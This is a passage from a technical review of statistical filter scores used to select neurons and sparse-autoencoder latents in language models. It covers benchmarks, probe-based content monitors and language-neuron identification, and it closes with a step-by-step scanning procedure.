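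For such cases they propose an iterative version. It screens the variables, runs a joint method on the shortlist and keeps the variables that method selects. It then regresses the response on those variables and screens the remaining ones by their correlation with the residuals, the part of the response that the regression does not explain. These steps repeat until the set is large enough. In the suppressor pair with a correlation of 0.9, neuron 2 has no correlation with the label. After the label is regressed on neuron 1, neuron 2 has a correlation of −0.40 with the residuals, which would put it near the top of the second list.

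Repeating the screening on residuals does not help with an XOR pair, because regressing the label on either neuron leaves residuals that are still uncorrelated with the other. For neurons in a language model, each round takes about one more pass over the text to compute the same running sums, with residuals in place of labels. This takes far less computation than a joint fit on the whole model, but none of the neuron studies covered here screens this way.

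Fan and Lv's theorem covers linear regression with numerical responses. Fan and Song extended the idea to logistic regression and related models in 2010. Neither result determines how many neurons to shortlist, but $n/\ln n$ is a useful comparison. Gurnee and colleagues had 10,000 examples for each two-word term, so $n/\ln n$ is about 1,086, close to the 1,024 neurons they kept.

### Benchmarks that use the mean difference

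Filter scores are now standard in evaluating SAEs. SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a sparse-probing test with 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, the programming language of a file, the topic of a news article or the profession of the person in a short biography. For each task, the test averages every latent's activation over the tokens of a text and keeps the k latents with the largest absolute mean difference. It then fits a logistic regression on them and reports accuracy on held-out texts. An SAE scores well if a few latents chosen this way are enough for the task.

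The result depends on both the SAE and the selection rule. At k = 1, ranking by raw mean difference can miss a latent that detects the concept perfectly but has small activations, and the SAE then gets a low score. At small k, an SAE also scores lower if it spreads a concept over several latents, or if its best pair includes a latent with a small mean difference. These effects may differ in size between types of SAE, so they can change the order in a comparison.

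Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that the SAEBench researchers had trained on Gemma-2-2B. With the same kind of selection and k = 16, newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Repeating the comparison with a second selection rule, such as Cohen's d, would show whether a small difference depends on the choice of rule. For SAEs of this size, the second rule would add almost nothing to the total computation.

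Shortcuts in the data also produce misleading scores. Three of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, on the topics of news articles, came from SAEBench. The same latent was the best single detector for all three, with AUROCs of about 0.99, and they attribute its success to text length. It also reached 1.0 on a task whose label was whether a text was short. The shortcut may be weaker in SAEBench itself, which averages over tokens, whereas they used the last token. If it remains, an SAE can score nearly perfectly on a topic task without a latent for the topic.

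### Monitoring with a thousand latents

Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI used the filter to build monitors that flag harassment, violence, false answers and negative sentiment from GPT-4o's activations. They took each latent's maximum over the tokens of a passage, ranked the 512,000 latents by absolute mean difference and trained a logistic regression on the top 1,000, partly to regularise the probe and partly to save computation. The moderation data had 2,610 expert-labelled passages, and balancing the classes for harassment probably left about 1,200 for training, so an unfiltered probe would have had over 400 weights per example.

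The length of the list mattered little. About 1,000 latents was roughly the best choice at every size of training set, but for harassment, with the most training data, a probe on 10 latents was competitive. With enough data, the SAE probes usually beat probes on the raw activations of the last token, except on sentiment. For sentiment, a probe on the latents at the last token alone did better, so taking the maximum over tokens seems to have added noise.

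Filtering also reduces the computation needed to run the finished monitor. The SAE originally kept only the 64 largest latents active, so finding the value of any one latent required computing all 512,000. Tillman and Mossing replaced that rule with a fixed threshold, so a monitor can compute each latent separately and needs only the 1,000 on its list.

Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the same rule at much smaller sample sizes, keeping 1,024 latents for SAE probes trained with as few as one positive example. With a single positive example, the mean difference is very noisy but can still be computed. Welch's t can't, because it needs a variance for each class. Doubling the positive class with examples written by GPT-4o mini improved the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling it with real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell,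 probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

### Language neurons scored by their distributions

A scan for language neurons can afford more than a mean. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of each neuron's activations in seven languages. For two languages with densities $p$ and $q$, the overlap is

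$$\int \min\big(p(v),\,q(v)\big)\,dv$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. It selects the neuron if that overlap falls below a threshold, and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group. The researchers estimated each density from 100,000 tokens with a 400-bin histogram that spans three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's mean. For the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, the histograms take about 5 gigabytes, while the activations would take 640 gigabytes.

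The study compared this score with two earlier ones based on how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language. Those earlier scores miss neurons that are positive in every language but much stronger in one, and neurons whose activations vary only below zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured the rise in loss. They divided the rise in the intended languages by the rise in the others. With equal numbers of neurons, this ratio was 4 to 8 times higher for the overlap score than for one firing-rate score and 1.1 to 1.9 times higher than for the other. Replacing the English neurons chosen by the firing-rate scores had no measurable effect, while replacing those chosen by overlap raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47.

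This is good evidence against reducing activations to on or off in gated models. It is weaker evidence against comparing means, because neither of the two earlier scores uses them. If each neuron's activations are normal with the same spread in two languages, the overlap is $2\Phi(-|d|/2)$, where $d$ is Cohen's d, so ranking by low overlap is the same as ranking by $|d|$. Both kinds of neuron that the firing-rate scores miss would usually also have different means in the two languages. Comparing the overlap score with Cohen's d, which needs no histograms, would show how much the full distribution adds.

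The grouping matters more for Chinese. Replacing the neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. Replacing the 232 neurons assigned to Chinese and Japanese together raised it by 1.24, and the loss on Japanese by 0.92. A score that compares Chinese with the other six languages would find these shared neurons but wouldn't show that they also respond to Japanese. A neuron that outputs 1 on both languages and 0 on the other five has a mean difference of 0.83 for Chinese, almost as high as the 1.0 of a neuron that outputs 1 only on Chinese.

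### A working procedure

The choice of score depends on the question, and on how the activations are distributed:

| Question | Score to start with |
|---|---|
| Which units change the residual stream most when the concept is present? | Mean difference times the length of the output vector |
| Which dense neurons separate the classes best? | Cohen's d, or Welch's t when positives are few |
| Which unit is a clean detector of a rare concept? | Average precision, or the Matthews correlation at a fixed threshold |
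| Which neurons respond in an unusual way, such as at both ends of their range? | Mutual information or distribution overlap, from histograms |
| Which neurons follow a numerical label? | Pearson and Spearman correlation, side by side |
| Which few neurons predict best together? | A shortlist by mean difference and Cohen's d, then adaptive thresholding or an L1 probe |

The scan itself then takes these steps:

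1. Choose negatives that include the nearest neighbours of the concept as well as ordinary text, and set aside test examples from different documents.
2. Reduce each passage to one value per neuron, by average or maximum, before scoring. Split gated neurons into their positive and negative parts.
3. Compute the sums in one pass. Normalise by the spread within the classes if k is small, add a small constant to the denominator, and drop units that are active on fewer than some minimum number of examples.
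4. Keep a generous shortlist, of several hundred to a thousand units, and store the activations of those units only. Every other score, the correlations within classes and the joint methods are now inexpensive.
5. If a predictor is the goal, regress the label on the chosen neurons and screen the whole model again with the residuals, to look for suppressors.
6. Fit a new probe on the chosen neurons, and compare it on the test examples with probes on random neurons and on the whole layer.

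After the filter, the most useful check is to read the texts on which a top unit and the label disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. Many sentences that were labelled acceptable but made the latent fire were ungrammatical. A vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels on 1,000 sentences. The latent's AUROC of 0.76 therefore partly reflected errors in the dataset. An ordinary logistic regression also revealed these errors, so the check does not require an SAE.

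It is also worth testing a detector on a different kind of text, since it can be nearly perfect on one dataset and poor on the next. The latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, because it does not fire on the French phrase at all. The automatic descriptions were only a rough guide to which latents would transfer. When a language model ranked the eight shortlisted latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, three of its top four had AUROCs above 0.6 in French. But the best latent in French, at 0.65, was described as being about laboratory equipment, and the model had ranked it last. Tillman and Mossing also found that probes on SAE latents transferred worse than probes on raw activations in two of the four shifts between kinds of text that they tried.
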